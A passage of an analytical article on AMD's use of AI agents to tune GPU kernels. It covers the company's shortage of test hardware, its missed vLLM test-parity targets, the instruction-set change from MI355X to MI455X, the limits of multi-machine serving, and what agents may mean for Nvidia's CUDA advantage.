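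By a rough calculation, agents could quickly use up the new hardware. The 2,000 GPUs fill 250 machines of eight, enough for 125 agents at a time if each needs two machines. That would serve about five engineers with 24 agents each, and all 8,000 GPUs would serve about 21. The real number would be higher, because agents spend part of their time reading and writing code, when others could use their machines. Simulators can also help by filtering out poor ideas before anyone tests them on hardware.

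Shan and colleagues say AMD has enough GPUs for work on a single machine. GEAK's published serving tests use no more than eight GPUs, so the GPU shortage probably had little effect on the run with the reported 21.8% gain. The shortage would matter much more if AMD wanted agents to optimize large clusters in the same way.

Even when each run fits on a single machine, though, many runs together can use a lot of computing time. If each of Boppana's 14,000 models had needed one GPU for 12 hours, the default time limit for a GEAK run under Hyperloom, the whole set would have occupied 2,000 GPUs for three and a half days. With eight GPUs per model, it would have occupied them for four weeks. Many of the actual runs were presumably shorter.

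### The missed goal for vLLM

The shortage has also slowed AMD's testing of vLLM. Some of vLLM's automated tests are merge-blocking, meaning nobody can add a change until it passes them. AMD wanted its merge-blocking tests to reach at least 90% parity with those for CUDA by the Advancing AI event on 23 July. Shan and colleagues report that AMD's vLLM team was making good progress until the company's leadership began moving the team's clusters to other work. Progress then reversed sharply in the week of the event, and AMD missed the goal.

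They blame AMD's reliance on temporary clusters, which engineers have to move from one cloud provider to another. AMD missed a second target for the same reason. It had planned to match Nvidia's nightly tests of network cards under Kubernetes, software many companies use to manage their servers, but its parity there was still 0%. The team working on SGLang did add nightly tests across two machines in June.

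AMD's *ROCm Becomes a First-Class Platform in the vLLM Ecosystem* gives a more flattering measure, the share of vLLM test groups that passed on AMD hardware, which rose from 37% in mid-November 2025 to 93% in mid-January 2026. This was a real improvement, but it doesn't show that AMD has parity in merge-blocking tests. If a test can't block a merge, a developer can merge a change that breaks vLLM on AMD's chips, and AMD has to find and fix the problem afterwards.

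The account of the shortage comes mainly from SemiAnalysis, which cites complaints from most of the AMD engineers it speaks to. theCUBE Research's *AMD calls its shot, but the real race is engineering velocity* accepts the general argument but says that, to its knowledge, nobody has independently verified the figures. The comparison with Nvidia is the hardest to check because neither company publishes the size of its development clusters.

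Before the recent surge in coding agents, TechPowerUp (2024) reported that AMD's software teams already had little access to GPUs and that the cloud company TensorWave had lent them machines for free. By mid-2025, SemiAnalysis was describing AMD's investment in its own development clusters. If the July account is right, demand for GPUs has grown faster than that investment.

AMD is not known to have publicly answered the July criticism. Its later announcements are about expanding its use of agents. In September, Bronsdon (2026) interviewed Elangovan in *Tuning GPU Performance with AI Agents* about agents that keep searching for better performance. Such agents would increase the demand for test hardware. It is unclear whether the 6,000 GPUs arrived on schedule or whether the vLLM team has since reached 90%.

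### A different instruction set on the MI455X

A kernel that GEAK tuned for the MI355X may be of little use on its successor, the MI455X. Shan and colleagues describe the two chips' instruction sets as completely different. Nvidia's new Rubin chips, by contrast, have an instruction set very similar to that of the previous generation, Blackwell. An assembly kernel for the MI355X won't run on the MI455X. A Triton kernel may compile for both, but its block sizes and schedule would still be tuned for the MI355X.

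The main differences for a kernel writer, from Shan and colleagues and from Zhao, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Attention Decode on AMD MI450 GPUs*, are:

| | MI355X | MI455X |
|---|---|---|
| Threads that execute together | 64 | 32 |
| Fast memory per processor | 160 KB | 320 KB |
| Main memory | 288 GB | 432 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | about 8 TB/s | 23.3 TB/s |
| Loading data into fast memory | Many small loads | One request for a whole block |

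Zhao and colleagues show how these differences affect the design of an attention kernel they wrote for the new generation. In their example, fetching a block of data takes about 1,000 clock cycles and computing on it takes 320. With two buffers in fast memory, the kernel can fetch one block while it works on another, but it still waits about 680 cycles for each load. The larger fast memory has room for a third buffer, which lets the kernel request data one step earlier and cuts the wait to about 360 cycles. They also found that the kernel should request data in rows of at least 128 bytes, and preferably 256, to avoid going through a cache. Their kernel reached 85% of peak memory bandwidth.

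Memory would still limit decode on the MI455X, as it did in the 21.8% case. On the MI355X, the dense layer from the earlier example needs 8.7 microseconds to read its weights and 1.7 to multiply them by 64 tokens. At the MI455X's peak rates, reading would take 3.0 microseconds and multiplying 0.4. A kernel that reads weights more efficiently would therefore still help, but GEAK would have to find a new way to write it, and the gain could be larger or smaller than 21.8%.

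AMD's published tests of GEAK version 4 cover only the MI300X class and the MI355X. In July, AMD listed the MI355X as the newest chip Hyperloom supported. AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026) says ROCm.AI is speeding up software work for the MI455X, but that is a broader claim than a measured GEAK speedup.

Supporting two instruction sets also means testing two sets of kernels. AMD had hoped to start nightly tests of vLLM and SGLang on the MI455X by the July event, but Shan and colleagues reported that the tests were delayed until October and that AMD was trying to start them sooner. On 22 July, SGLang's nightly job for the chip built the software but didn't run it, because the project had no MI455X machine to test on.

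By October, AMD had at least one model running fast on the new hardware. PCQuest's *AMD challenges Nvidia with new Instinct MI400 GPUs* reports that AMD measured 21,333 tokens per second per GPU for DeepSeek-R1, up to 30% more than Nvidia's published result for Rubin. AMD ran this test itself. All the requests were available at the start, so the result gives little information about response times for live users, and it doesn't show what agents contributed.

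Agents could still help most on a new chip, because it has few well-tuned kernels for them to beat. OpenAI's Philippe Tillet said in July that one engineer needed only a few days to confirm that everything worked on AMD's new racks, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic expects its first chips of this generation in the first half of 2027, which will test whether it can repeat the three-day port it reported for the MI355X.

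### Serving across many machines

A faster kernel may raise throughput less when a service splits a model's work among many machines, as large AI services increasingly do. One method, disaggregated serving, runs prefill and decode on separate machines so that long prompts don't interrupt replies already in progress. The prefill machines must then send each request's KV cache over the network. Shan and colleagues estimate that an 8,192-token prompt for DeepSeek-R1 produces about 290 megabytes of cache. At 341 gigabits a second, a speed AMD's software has reached between two MI355X machines, the transfer takes about 7 milliseconds.

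When prefill and decode run on separate machines, faster decode may not increase throughput. Suppose the prefill machines can handle 10 requests a second and the decode machines 12. A 21.8% improvement raises the decode limit to 14.6, but the service still handles only 10. To benefit, the operator has to move some machines from decode to prefill, which is a scheduling decision.

Another method, wide expert parallelism, spreads a mixture-of-experts model over more GPUs. DeepSeek-R1 has 256 routed experts in each mixture-of-experts layer, so going from eight GPUs to 64 cuts the number each GPU holds per layer from 32 to four. This leaves more memory for KV caches and allows larger batches, so each expert processes more tokens at a time. However, the GPUs have to exchange tokens over the network at every such layer.

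Communication time reduces the throughput gain from a faster kernel. For example, if a kernel takes 36 of 100 units of running time and becomes twice as fast, throughput rises by 22%. If communication adds another 25 units, the same speedup cuts the total from 125 to 107, and throughput rises by 17%. Engineers can overlap some communication with calculation, but that requires careful scheduling.

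Good distributed software can raise throughput more than a typical kernel improvement does. For DeepSeek-R1 on AMD hardware, Shan and colleagues report that disaggregated serving gave two to three times the throughput of a single-machine setup at the same speed per user. AMD's other disaggregated setups were often slower than one machine or only slightly faster. The individual features work, but combining them can cause failures. A memory fault took one Kimi configuration out of testing, and another only runs with HIP graphs turned off.

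An agent could work on these problems, but each experiment needs several machines. GEAK's end-to-end program optimizes one model server, and by default Hyperloom skips its routine for rewriting communication kernels when GEAK controls the optimization. AMD's communication library, MoRI, relies heavily on people. Shan and colleagues count only five or six engineers behind its plans for the second half of 2026.

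New hardware may ease part of the problem. AMD says MI355X clusters usually connect eight-GPU machines by Ethernet, whereas its new Helios rack puts 72 MI455X GPUs in one pod with shared memory. More models will fit inside a single fast network. Software still has to divide the work among the 72 GPUs, and in July, wide expert parallelism did not yet run on the MI455X.

### Does this weaken Nvidia's advantage?

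For years, Nvidia's larger software workforce and the large amount of code written for CUDA have made it hard for customers to switch. Shan and colleagues argue that agents make both less valuable. Their team of "2.5 engineers" uses agents to get new models running on chips from several manufacturers and to fix bugs in vLLM. They say the team could not have done this work as quickly three to six months earlier. AMD may benefit more than most chip makers because its compiler and most of its kernels are open source, so an agent can read and change them.

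AMD executive Andrew Dieckman said in July that customers almost never brought up CUDA with him. His colleague Boppana said that some AI-written kernels were better than the best manually tuned ones. Both men have a commercial interest in these claims, and Dieckman's remark may mostly reflect who his customers are, since a company that buys AMD GPUs by the thousand has usually already decided it can manage without CUDA.

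Nvidia can use the same tools. According to Tom's Hardware, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in April that the company uses "a ton of AI" to create its kernels and that nobody knows its architecture better. Nvidia also has far more test hardware, if SemiAnalysis is right, and its instruction sets are similar across generations, so more old work carries over to new chips. It also had a long head start in multi-machine serving. Open software for CUDA combined disaggregation with wide expert parallelism from early 2024, while AMD's first public recipe for this appeared in January 2026.

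Agents could still narrow the gap between AMD and Nvidia even if both companies use them equally well. They tend to find their largest gains in poorly tuned kernels, and AMD probably has more of those. If AMD's software reached 60% of what its hardware allows and Nvidia's reached 85%, and agents closed half of each company's shortfall, AMD would improve by a third and Nvidia by less than a tenth. This hypothetical example assumes that AMD can test its changes as quickly as Nvidia can, which the GPU shortage puts in doubt.

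The shortage matters less to AMD's largest customers. Anthropic and Meta have their own AMD GPUs, engineers and agents, and can tune kernels for their own models without waiting for AMD. A smaller company that rents a few machines and installs the standard version of vLLM depends much more on the tests that AMD has struggled to run.
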